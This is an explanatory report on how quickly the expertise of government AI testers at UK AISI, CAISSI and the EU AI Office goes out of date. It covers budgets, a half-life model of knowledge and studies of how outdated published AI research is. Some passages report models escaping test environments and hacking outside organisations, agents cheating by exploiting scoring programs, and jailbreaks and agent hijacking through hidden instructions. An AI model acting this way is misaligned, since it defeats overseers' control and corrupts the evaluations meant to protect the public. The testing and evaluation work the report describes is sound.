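# How fast machine-learning expertise goes out of date among government technical staff, and how governments keep it current

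## The staff, their work and the knowledge it needs

Several governments employ engineers and scientists to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often before their public release. These testers assess whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or design a pathogen, and how easily a user could get around the developer's safeguards. Their units are small, and new models appear so often that a method they relied on last year may no longer work. How fast their expertise goes out of date, and what a government can do about it, depends on their daily work and the knowledge it requires.

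### The institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote to the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In its annual report of July 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. UK AISI says its budget is £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its researchers study cyber misuse, the strength of developers' safeguards, whether models behave as intended, whether models could copy themselves or evade control, and how far they can sway people's opinions.

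Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that reports to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. It took its present name in autumn 2026. CAISSI's careers page lists six teams. One handles agreements with companies and work on standards. The others cover cyber, chemistry and biology, the general capabilities of American and foreign models, the measurement of AI in real workplaces, and the security of agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human help. None of the six was hiring on 30 September 2026.

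The careers page gives no headcount. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Dividing UK AISI's hundred-odd technical staff by three suggests a unit of a few dozen people, though this is not a count of American testers because the ratio compares whole organisations.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over AI companies, whereas UK AISI and CAISI depend on what companies agree to. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to frontier models, and companies that fail to comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives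 125 staff for the whole office in late 2025, including lawyers and economists. By August 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only one of the office's six units, A3, supervises the most capable models. Stan reports that A3 has 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reports 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the office is expanding by "an additional 38 people". That number is so close to the size of A3 that AP may have counted the existing unit as new recruits.

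The AI Office's safety unit, A3, has 36 or 37 staff, while the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models wanted it to have 100. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the unit with METR, a private organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR has 30 employees and works almost entirely on the risks from agents, whereas A3 has to cover every systemic risk with only a few more people. The comparison is a little unfair, since the law obliges companies to send the AI Office their own test results and A3 need not produce everything itself, but the unit still needs staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. National authorities will add to the total. A German draft law provides for 100 posts, though those staff will also run a supervised testing scheme and a help desk for companies.

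### The British and American budgets

Published estimates of the funding gap between the US institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, differ. In November, AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. In July, Transformer had put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both can be right because they count different US funding. AP counted only the annual allocation, which FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* shows unchanged over three fiscal years. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI receives over two years, for a total of about $15 million.

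There are also two British figures to choose from. UK AISI's own figure is £66 million a year. DSIT sets aside £240 million over the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the four combinations are as follows.

| UK AISI's yearly budget | Against $10 million (allocation only) | Against $15 million (with the loan) |
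|---|---|---|
| £60 million, or $80.5 million | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |
| £66 million, or $88.6 million | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |

AP did not state its British figure, but its ratio of one-eighth fits the lower one, and "almost six times" fits the higher. The loan explains all of the disagreement between the two ratios, and the choice of British figure, if anything, narrows it. AP's ratio is the better guide to what CAISSI can count on each year, because the loan runs out.

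Both ratios are already out of date. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised UK AISI an additional £120 million but did not state the period. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists the sum among the measures in the October Budget. If the government spread the money over the same four years, the British average would rise to £90 million, about twelve times the American allocation. A bill before Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million.

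### One test, from arrival to report

Leading developers give two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, early access to nearly finished models by agreement. Testers don't need permission to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and NIST announced the evaluation on its website.

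Before running any tests, testers have to work out what kind of model they have, which requires knowing how developers train models. Training begins with pretraining, the broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In later stages, the developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Many developers now also produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so more computation at the time of use can improve the result. If the questions from an old test were in the pretraining data, a high score may reflect memorised answers. If the company supplies a version without the trained refusals, testers can measure what the model is able to do, but they can't use that version to assess the protections in the public one. A time limit that suited last year's models may stop a reasoning model before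 it finishes.

Staff must next design the experiment, which draws mostly on knowledge older than AI. They pick tasks, choose earlier models for comparison, and decide how many attempts to allow, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. One CAISSI team checks whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity), whether its scores predict performance elsewhere (predictive validity), and whether the data support the conclusion (statistical validity). The same team runs uplift studies, which usually compare people who work with a model's help to people who work without it. Another CAISSI team works on measures of partial progress, because when every model fails a very hard task, they all score zero, even if one got nowhere and another stopped one step short.

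To test a model as an agent, engineers build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a budget. For a cyber task, the harness might provide a command line, a place to keep notes, a description of the target and a limit on computation. Getting the model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. It is easy to do badly without noticing, because a clumsy harness and a weak model both produce low scores. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that low-budget tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

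The engineers must also keep the agent inside the test. That same month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Engineers who build harnesses for such models therefore need to know network security as well as machine learning.

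Once the harness works, the subject specialists take over. UK AISI's cyber team builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving hidden text. CAISSI's cyber staff test whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, sometimes with help from a human expert. Its chemistry and biology staff test how well models predict and design biological molecules. A general machine-learning engineer can run these tests but cannot easily judge the output. It takes a security researcher to see that an attack succeeded only because the exercise had an unintended flaw, and a biologist to say whether a plausible-looking design would matter in a laboratory.

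Testers also attack the models' safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. With agents, they also try agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email, divert it from its user's task. CAISSI's agent security team does this both by hand and with automated tools. The skill consists largely of knowing which tricks have worked, on which models, and what developers have since done to block them.

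Staff then have to read the long record of steps an agent leaves behind, because a score based only on the last step can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the booking was correct, and would miss a serious mistake made along the way. An agent may also cheat, for example by exploiting the scoring program instead of solving the task, a problem CAISI covers in its research post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. To catch such problems, a reader needs some knowledge of the subject being tested and the harness, and a sense of how current models tend to go wrong.

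Last, the team writes up its findings for the company, which can still fix problems before release, and for officials, who may never have seen a harness. The public sees at most part of these findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents published with their latest models, credited UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. These credits are a poor measure of competence, though, because teams can also share findings privately, and the US administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

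### Three ways to lose expertise

A team that can do all of this today may be unable to do it in two years. One cause is obsolescence, in which knowledge loses value because the world has changed, not because the person has forgotten it. For example, a tester may still remember how to check a model's final answer, but checking only the answer is no longer enough now that models have become agents. The only remedy for obsolescence is contact with what is new, whether through the latest models, current research or colleagues who have recently worked at a company that builds models.

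Staff can also forget knowledge that is still current. A specialist in software attacks who spent a year writing guidance and briefings would return to technical work slower and less confident, even if attack methods had not changed. Small units are exposed to this because the same people test and advise. CAISSI's Frontier Assessment team, for example, collaborates on pre-release evaluations and also writes reports and memos for the rest of the government. It is uncertain how much skill AI testers lose this way, but the remedy is regular practice, for which an old model is often good enough.

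When staff leave, their unit loses knowledge that is still current. In October 2026 the White House was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Their knowledge would stay within the government, but further from the tests. Others leave government altogether, and pay is one obvious reason. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI, against $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. Better pay, quick hiring, shared code, written procedures and a few weeks' overlap between the person leaving and the successor all help limit the loss of knowledge. A unit with no open posts can use only some of these measures.

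A remedy for one kind of lost expertise can fail to help with another, or even make it worse. A pay rise may keep an engineer in her post for ten years, but it doesn't update her knowledge of the latest models. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress he wanted talented people to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Such appointments bring in recent knowledge from outside, but they also mean that staff leave regularly.

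## What a half-life of expertise means and how it is calculated

How often a unit needs new people or fresh training depends on how quickly its existing knowledge loses value. Writers on training usually express that speed as a half-life, the time in which half of a stock of knowledge loses its value, assuming that the same proportion is lost each year. The term comes from the physics of radioactive decay. It spread among people who study scientific literature after a 1960 article by Burton and Kebler, according to *The 'Half‐Life' of Periodical Literature*. Burton and Kebler noted that articles become obsolete but do not disintegrate, so the comparison with physics was always loose. In their field, the half-life came to mean the period in which half of the literature now in use appeared. This measures how recent people's reading is, so a fast-growing field will have a short half-life even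 if its old articles are as good as ever, because most of its articles are new.

### The formula

For a person's expertise, let K(t) be the share of the original knowledge that still has value after t years without any new learning. Some of that knowledge, such as how to design a fair comparison, may never age. Call this durable share d. The rest loses half its value every h years:

K(t) = d + (1 − d) · 2^(−t/h)

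At the start, t is zero and K is 1, or 100%. As the years pass, K falls towards d but never below it.

Suppose h is 18 months and a tester learns nothing for three years. That is two half-lives, so the perishable part of her knowledge shrinks to a quarter of its value. If all of her knowledge is perishable (d = 0), she keeps 25% of its value. If half of it is durable (d = 0.5), she keeps that half and a quarter of the other half, or 62.5%. These values of h and d are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and don't come from studies of AI testers.

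Most people do learn at work. With d = 0, a stock of knowledge K loses value at a rate of K · ln 2 / h a year, where ln 2 is about 0.693, and keeping the stock constant means relearning the same amount. With a half-life of 18 months, that is 46% of the stock every year. A person who learned nothing for a year would lose only 37%, because her losses would slow as her stock shrank.

The table applies the formula to the 18-month assumption and to the two half-lives that writers on training quote most often.

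| Half-life | Left after three years, d = 0 | Left after three years, d = 0.5 | Yearly relearning needed to stay level, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 66% | 83% | 14% |
| 2.5 years | 44% | 72% | 28% |
| 18 months | 25% | 62.5% | 46% |

Over three years, making half of the knowledge durable preserves about as much knowledge as lengthening the half-life from 18 months to five years. An argument about the right half-life (h) therefore also needs to address the durable share (d).

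The relearning rate also determines how much working time a tester needs to stay current. If her original stock of knowledge took a year of full-time study, and replacing a piece of knowledge takes as long as learning it did, a tester with an 18-month half-life needs 24 weeks of study a year to maintain that stock. If half her knowledge is durable (d = 0.5), she needs 12. If none is durable and she gets only ten weeks a year, her stock settles at a little over 40% of its original size, the level at which ten weeks of study replaces what she loses each year.

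The economist Sherwin Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, used the same accounting for each year, in which what a person learns equals the net change in their stock of knowledge plus what that stock lost. He added that what people already know affects how efficiently they learn, which the simple formula leaves out. If old knowledge makes new knowledge easier to pick up, a tester who falls behind will also find it harder to catch up. She could then need more than the 24 weeks, while a colleague who never fell behind could need less.

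### Where "five years" and "2.5 years" come from

Claims about the half-life of professional knowledge are more than sixty years old, and the early ones were about engineers. Time reported that, "by one estimate", new engineering graduates had a professional half-life of about ten years, so half of what they knew would be obsolete in 1973. In 1971 a newspaper article, *Working world's obsolescence*, gave a half-life of four to seven years for someone who had graduated in 1960, and described that person's knowledge as obsolete after eight to 14 years, which is exactly double. This is a misunderstanding of the term, because a quarter of the value is left after two half-lives. The value would reach zero by then only if the same amount were lost each year.

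One early estimate was based on data. According to ERE's *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, a critique of the half-life idea, a professor at the Philadelphia College of Textiles and Science published a paper in May 1969 that used how quickly course names changed in five engineering programmes to estimate how fast engineers' knowledge became obsolete. ERE treats this paper as the source of today's claims about skills, but the idea is older, since Time had printed its ten-year figure several years before. Course names are also weak evidence, because a department can rewrite a course and keep its title, or rename it to attract students and teach the same material.

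The five-year figure dates back to at least 1975, when *A new look at continuing education* (1975) applied it to biomedical knowledge. Much later, writers began to apply it to skills of every kind. In TD Magazine's interview *John Seely Brown* (2013), Brown, a former director of the Xerox research centre PARC, said that a given skill had a half-life of about five years. He referred to his book *A New Culture of Learning* but offered no data in the interview. McGee's Musings' *Taking the half-life of knowledge seriously* (2019) reports that James Plummer, when he was dean of engineering at Stanford, put the half-life of engineering knowledge at three to five years.

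The version that employers now repeat owes much to a 2019 report from IBM's research institute, *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap*. In it, LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues wrote that professional skills once had a half-life of 10 to 15 years and now had one of five, "even shorter for technical skills". Their only reference for the passage is a World Economic Forum blog post by Stephane Kasriel, *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017). Kasriel's sentence begins "If the half-life of a job skill is about five years". He gave no source for the number, and he mentioned neither the earlier 10 to 15 years nor a shorter figure for technical skills. He used the number to illustrate his advice that readers review their skills every two or three years.

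Later writers made the claim look better supported than it was. *Employers Need to Broaden Strategies to Close Skills Gap*, from the human-resources association SHRM, presented the five-year figure as a finding from IBM's survey of more than 5,250 executives. It also gave critical thinking, collaboration and communication as examples of skills with a five-year half-life, although other writers on the subject cite these as durable. *The Half-life of Skills* (2021), from the training company Emeritus, described Kasriel's post as "World Economic Forum research" and said the figure was by then closer to four years, without explaining where that number came from.

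The figure of 2.5 years seems to come from halving five years. The consultancy BCG wrote in 2023 that the average half-life of skills was under five years, "and half that in some tech fields". BCG had worked with a Harvard laboratory and interviewed leaders at almost 40 organisations about how companies retrain people, but a few dozen interviews on that subject could not produce a rate of decay. World Education's *Skills Aren’t Soft or Hard — They’re Durable or Perishable* repeats the same figures, five years for most skills and about two and a half for technical ones.

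Elsewhere, 2.5 years is only a boundary between categories, not a measurement of how long any skill lasts. SkillsDB (2022) reports a scheme from *Chief Learning Officer* magazine that sorts skills by whether they last less than 2.5 years, 2.5 to 7.5 years, or longer. The number nevertheless continues to gain authority. The Interview Guys' *Your Resume Has a Half-Life Now* cites an IBM article of February 2026 for a range of 2.5 to 5 years and describes it as IBM's own research.

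Some of the shortest figures don't measure the half-life of expertise. *Your Tech Skills Have a Two Year Half-Life* (itwbennett, 2011) repeats a claim by Eric Bloom, a coach for technology managers, that a technical worker's skills would be half as marketable in two years. Marketability depends on employer demand, which can fall while a skill is still useful. The World Economic Forum's *These are the most important skills you need to be successful* (2019), which quotes executives of two training companies, gives technical skills an average "lifespan" of roughly 18 months. That might mean the time until a skill is worthless or the time until it needs an update, neither of which is a half-life.

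The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* drew on a survey of more than 1,000 employers, who expected 39% of workers' core skills to change or become obsolete by 2030, according to The Interview Guys. If all of that change were a steady loss over five years, the half-life would be about seven years. The Forum's video *A Future Ready Workforce* uses a turnover of 30% every five years, which implies a half-life of nearly ten years. Both estimates are probably too short, because a skill can change without losing its value. A 2026 survey by Fuel50, a company that sells talent software, suggests that skills go out of date faster. Of more than 800 human-resources staff, 53% said that critical skills in their industry went stale within three years, and 15% said within one. The respondents gave opinions about whole industries and did not have to show what any particular worker could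 no longer do.

In RedThread Research's *Debunking the Proposed Half-Life of a Skill*, Matthew Daniel of the education company Guild Education rejects the range of 2.5 to 5 years altogether. ERE's critique supports a similar position with an analysis of 80 million job advertisements, in which seven of the ten most requested skills were durable skills that appear year after year. This is a fair reason to doubt that d is zero, but it doesn't show how large d is for any one job, since an employer who always asks for good communication may also need engineers who know this year's tools. Neither the popular figures nor the critiques of them provide a usable number for AI testers.

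### Estimating the loss from pay

Rosen tried to measure the loss by inferring it from earnings. If employers pay people in proportion to the value of what they know, a fall in that value should show up in their pay. He noted that researchers can also observe the loss directly, by testing people at different ages or by tracking how long scientific publications stay in use.

He separated two kinds of loss. Obsolescence comes with calendar time, as when research shows that something taught earlier was wrong or less general than people thought, or a new production method makes an old skill useless. Depreciation comes with a person's age and includes illness and declining mental and physical capacity. He also pointed out that new knowledge does not always invalidate old knowledge. When it doesn't, an older worker knows as much as before and falls behind only relative to newer graduates.

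Earnings rose for at least 15 years after graduation at every level of schooling. This contradicts the simple model Rosen considered first, in which people learn only at school, their knowledge then deteriorates, and older workers therefore earn less than younger ones. People must also be learning at work. Pay then reflects both learning and loss of knowledge, and a researcher cannot tell from pay alone how much of each took place. To separate them, Rosen assumed that jobs differ in how much they teach and that workers accept lower pay now for a job that will teach them more.

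Rosen fitted this model to the 1959 earnings of white male high-school and college graduates, taken from the 1960 census. He could not determine the rate of loss from these data, because the same curve of lifetime pay could describe a man who learns efficiently but whose knowledge decays quickly, or one who learns less efficiently but whose knowledge decays slowly. Earnings near the end of working life would have helped to distinguish the two, but the samples at those ages were too small. Rosen could suggest only minimum rates of loss, about 10% a year for college graduates and 15% for high-school graduates, which correspond to half-lives of at most 6.6 and 4.3 years.

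The two numbers are poor support for the popular five-year figure, although they fall on either side of it. They are upper limits, they combine obsolescence with ageing, and Rosen called them "implausibly small". He suspected that the data or his mathematical assumptions might be at fault. He also compared high-school graduates from before and after the end of the Second World War, and found no sign that later generations left school with more valuable knowledge. This does not rule out an improvement in schooling, because later graduates may have come from a wider range of ability.

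His more reliable result is that anyone who estimates how fast knowledge ages from workers' performance or pay has to account for what those workers learned in the meantime. If a unit's testers perform as well as they did two years ago, their knowledge may have lasted, or they may be spending half their time catching up. Pay would be an especially bad guide inside government, where salaries depend more on grades and bands than on the value of what an engineer knows.

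### Forgetting

Psychologists who study skill loss usually mean a decline in a person's ability through lack of practice, rather than obsolescence, in which the task itself changes. *Research Report—Skill Loss, Part I* (Annett, Wilson and Piech, 1981) disputes the belief that nobody forgets how to ride a bicycle. People who return to cycling after many years rarely fall off as they did when they were learning, but there is ample evidence that skills get worse without regular practice, even when the task stays the same, which is why accomplished musicians and athletes keep practising.

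The half-life formula can also describe forgetting, but t is then the time since the person last practised, which a week of practice can reset. When the formula describes obsolescence, t is the time since the person last learned what was current, and practising on old models doesn't reset it. A half-life from a study of forgetting therefore can't be used as a half-life of obsolescence, even for the same skill.

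An institute could distinguish forgetting from obsolescence by giving its testers a task from two years ago and a comparable task built around a current model, then comparing the results with their scores from two years earlier. A tester who does worse on the old task than she did then has forgotten something. If she does as well as before on the old task but badly on the new one, her knowledge has become obsolete. Making the tasks comparable would be the hard part, since the newer one may be more difficult.

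### Sudden losses and mixed rates

The formula assumes that knowledge loses the same fraction of its value in every period. This assumption is reasonable when a person knows many separate things. Suppose a tester relies on 100 techniques, and each has the same chance of becoming useless in any given month, regardless of its age or what happens to the others. With a half-life of 18 months, the number that still work would fall gradually to about 50 after 18 months and about 25 after three years, even though each technique stops working suddenly.

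For a tester who relies on one technique, the same half-life means that after 18 months she is equally likely to have lost all of her expertise or none of it. The smooth curve is an average of these two outcomes, so she will not experience the gradual decline it shows.

Knowledge of AI probably goes out of date more like a single technique than like a hundred separate ones, because the losses are not independent. Reasoning models undermined old time limits, and agents undermined scoring by the final answer alone. Such a change can overturn many habits within a few months, after a long period in which very little went out of date. A half-life calculated during the quiet period would be far too long, and one calculated across the change would be too short for the years that followed. A unit that planned its training around the first number would be unprepared for the next change, while one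 that used the second would spend heavily on courses nobody needed yet.

The other difficulty is that different parts of the same person's knowledge age at different speeds. The durable share d allows for this roughly by dividing knowledge into a part that ages and a part that never does. A more realistic calculation gives each part its own half-life and adds up what remains of each. If half of a tester's expertise is knowledge of jailbreaks, with a half-life of six months, and the other half is experimental design, with a half-life of ten years, then half of the total value is gone after about 19 months without learning. Someone who measured her expertise then might conclude that its half-life is 19 months and predict that 25% would remain after another 19 months. The actual figure would be about 41%, nearly all of it experimental design, and the total would not fall to 25% until ten years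 after the start.

The single figure would also produce a bad training plan. With a half-life of 19 months for everything, she would relearn about 43% of each subject every year. At the assumed rates, she would need to relearn only 7% of experimental design each year to keep her knowledge current, but 139% of what she knows about jailbreaks, which means replacing all of it roughly every nine months.

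## How old the published evidence on AI models is

A tester who has to replace what she knows about jailbreaks every nine months needs a steady supply of new material. Published research is the easiest to get, but it arrives late. Before she can read about a model, other researchers have to gain access to it, run experiments, write up the results and, if they want to publish in a journal, wait for reviewers. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing new models. If she reads the paper a year after it comes out, she adds another year to the delay.

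All of this delay affects staff who learn from papers, so t in the half-life formula is already above zero when they start reading. With a half-life of 18 months and no durable share, results on a model that is nine months old at publication have lost 29% of their value by then.

### From a model's release to a paper about it

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) gathered a small collection of 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and counted the days from the release of the newest model in each study to its publication. The median was 281 days, or about nine months. The middle half of the studies fell between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939 days.

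The median age of the newest model in each paper was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which are posted online without waiting for peer review. A tester who reads preprints would seem to gain about 11 months, but some new preprints cover only older models. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Slow publishing doesn't always explain the delay. One paper came out three days after its acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old.

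The count makes the papers look more current than they are, because it uses each paper's newest model even where most of the analysis relied on older ones. Of the 40 studies, 35 used at least one model from a family that already had a public successor. Only three research teams clearly reran any of their tests on a successor before publishing.

Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover many subjects, without a fixed search, and finished in two days with an AI model's help. No second person checked the selection. The 281-day figure therefore describes only these 40 studies, not the whole field. The "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and Iacono doesn't estimate a rate of decay.

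Iacono also argues that the age of a paper matters less than the kind of claim it makes. One new model can overturn the claim that AI cannot do a certain task, but a finding about how far students trust a chatbot may hold for years. This distinction resembles the one between the perishable and durable parts of a tester's knowledge. Iacono proposes these categories but has not tested how long claims of each kind last.

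### The growing delay in medicine

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) used a much larger sample of 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. About half of them, 5,775, named a model in the title or abstract and had the information needed to calculate a delay. The mean delay rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

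Part of this rise was bound to happen, because a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean delay would have reached 33 months. By moving to newer models, they avoided a little over half of that increase.

Among studies that ran their own tests, the most rigorous used the oldest models. The newest model in the median randomised trial was 21 months old, compared with three months in the median preprint. This is relevant to government testers because their uplift studies make the same kind of comparison as a trial.

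Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers' choice of model rather than to how long trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials, but 16% of preprints, used a model family that its developer had since discontinued. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other work.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If a team chooses a current model but takes two years to run a trial, the developer may have dropped the model by the end, so slow work can produce the same pattern as a poor choice of model. The measure also seems to treat studies as if they had used later releases from the family they name. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, yet papers on it published over more than three years show a median delay of only one quarter. When the researchers assumed instead that each study had used the earliest release in its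 family, the delay grew about twice as fast. The comparison also included only 22 trials of families still in development. Trials may well be slow after all, and 18 months may understate the current delay.

### Distance from the best model

A count of days doesn't show how much better the newer models are. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests of AI models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

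Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, and found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. For the 12,668 papers they could score, they compared the highest-scoring model in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time of the test.

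The median paper was 10.45 points behind. Successive models from the same product line differ by about 12 points on average, so the typical research team was almost a generation behind when it ran its test, even before writing and review.

That figure depends heavily on a guess about when tests were run. Most authors don't give a date, and where it was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed 365 days instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points in the 746 scored papers that do include a date. The gap may be smaller in those papers because researchers who record their dates are more careful in general and choose newer models, or 180 days may be too short for the literature as a whole. In either case, the typical gap at the time of testing could be well below 10 points.

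A reader can largely ignore this problem. She learns of the result on the day of publication at the earliest, so what matters to her is the best model on that day, regardless of the test date. Assuming a delay of zero gives nearly the distance to that model, with a median of 14.84 points. This is probably a slight underestimate, because papers that state a test date are still measured as of that date.

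The gap between the models tested in papers and the best models available is growing. Measured at the time of testing, it widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Measured against the best model in the month of publication, the average gap rose from 7.64 points in April 2023 to 22.46 in April 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, the top model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. This agrees with the trend in medicine, though the two teams used different measures and neither repeated the other's work.

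Some researchers fall behind because they test a cheaper version of a current model, though the size of this effect is uncertain. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model of the same family and about the same age was available, and the median difference was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for well over half of the papers. Their recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval the method allowed. Correcting GPT-4's date by one day excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points. On another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median difference is zero.

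Papers often leave out the details a tester would need to adjust for the age of a result. Among the papers whose full text the researchers could read, 18% gave a test date. Of those on reasoning models, 21% stated whether reasoning was on. Just over half of all abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested, and this has become more common. A tester who reads only the abstract may not learn that the result is about a two-year-old model without tools.

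She also can't correct for age by distrusting only the papers that report failure. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in age between the models tested in papers that conclude AI performs badly and those tested in papers that conclude it performs well.

The study did not repeat any experiments, so a large gap doesn't show that a newer model would change a paper's conclusion. The sample also consists mostly of work in applied fields such as medicine and education, while a government tester may read mainly about cyber-attacks or safeguards. The median gap at the time of testing ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, so the papers a tester reads could be more or less current than the average paper in the sample.

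### A worked example

Suppose a paper published today, in October 2026, reports tests of a model that was the best available at its release nine months ago. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, the model in the paper is now 10.5 to 11.3 points behind the best one, or almost a generation.

The table applies the calculation to the typical delays above. Each row assumes that the paper appears today and that its model led the index when the model was released.

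| Type of evidence | Age of the newest model | Points behind the best model today |
|---|---|---|
| Median preprint in Iacono's collection | 56 days | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| The paper in the example | 9 months | 10.5 to 11.3 |
| Median journal article in Iacono's collection | 395 days | 15.2 to 16.2 |
| Median randomised trial in medicine | 21 months | 24.5 to 26.3 |

If the tester waits a year before reading the nine-month-old result, the model will be 21 months old. She will then be as far behind as someone who reads the median medical trial on the day it is published. If the tested model was also weaker to begin with, she will be even further behind.

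The calculation treats progress as steady, but the best score jumps when a stronger model is released. A 56-day-old model may still be the best, or a rival may have overtaken it by several points last week. The calculation also can't predict how performance on any one task will change. Iacono cites OpenAI's own figures, which show scores on four tests rising by between 5.8 and 15.1 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. A tester would still have to run the test to find out whether a model can now complete a particular attack.

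### Models that fall out of use

To check whether an old result still holds, a tester would ideally run the same experiment on the old model and a new one, with the same harness. This is possible only while the old model is available. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined how long models stay available. They used a language model to find the names of AI models in PubMed abstracts, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common ones. This gave them 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers.

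In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had withdrawn the model by the time the paper appeared or would do so within two years. The model had already been withdrawn at publication in only 2.9%. That share was much higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it came out after it was retired. GPT-4, the most common model in the sample, is due to be retired on 23 October 2026.

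The figures come only from abstracts, and developers can change their schedules. Wolfrath and colleagues give two totals for the abstracts they screened, 61,077 and 65,955, but their percentages fit only the first. Even so, once a model is no longer available, a tester who gets a different score on its successor can't easily tell whether the model or her own set-up caused the difference.

Scientists also seem to switch models more quickly than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. A paper counted as using a model only if the model was part of the research method, for example as a tool for sorting documents. Trišović measured each model's time to peak use and its "lifespan", the time its use then stayed above half of that peak.

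With each later year of release, models reached peak use 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. Some of this trend may arise because the data end in 2025, too early for a 2023 model to show a peak at four years, and because Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. The trend remained when the analysis included only models that had reached a minimum age, but the newest models have not been out long enough to test it well.

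A model's shorter lifespan gives a tester less time to benefit from specialising in it. But her knowledge can stay useful after scientists stop using the model. They may have switched because a cheaper one arrived, and much of what she learned about the old model's weaknesses may still apply to its successor.

### The age of references

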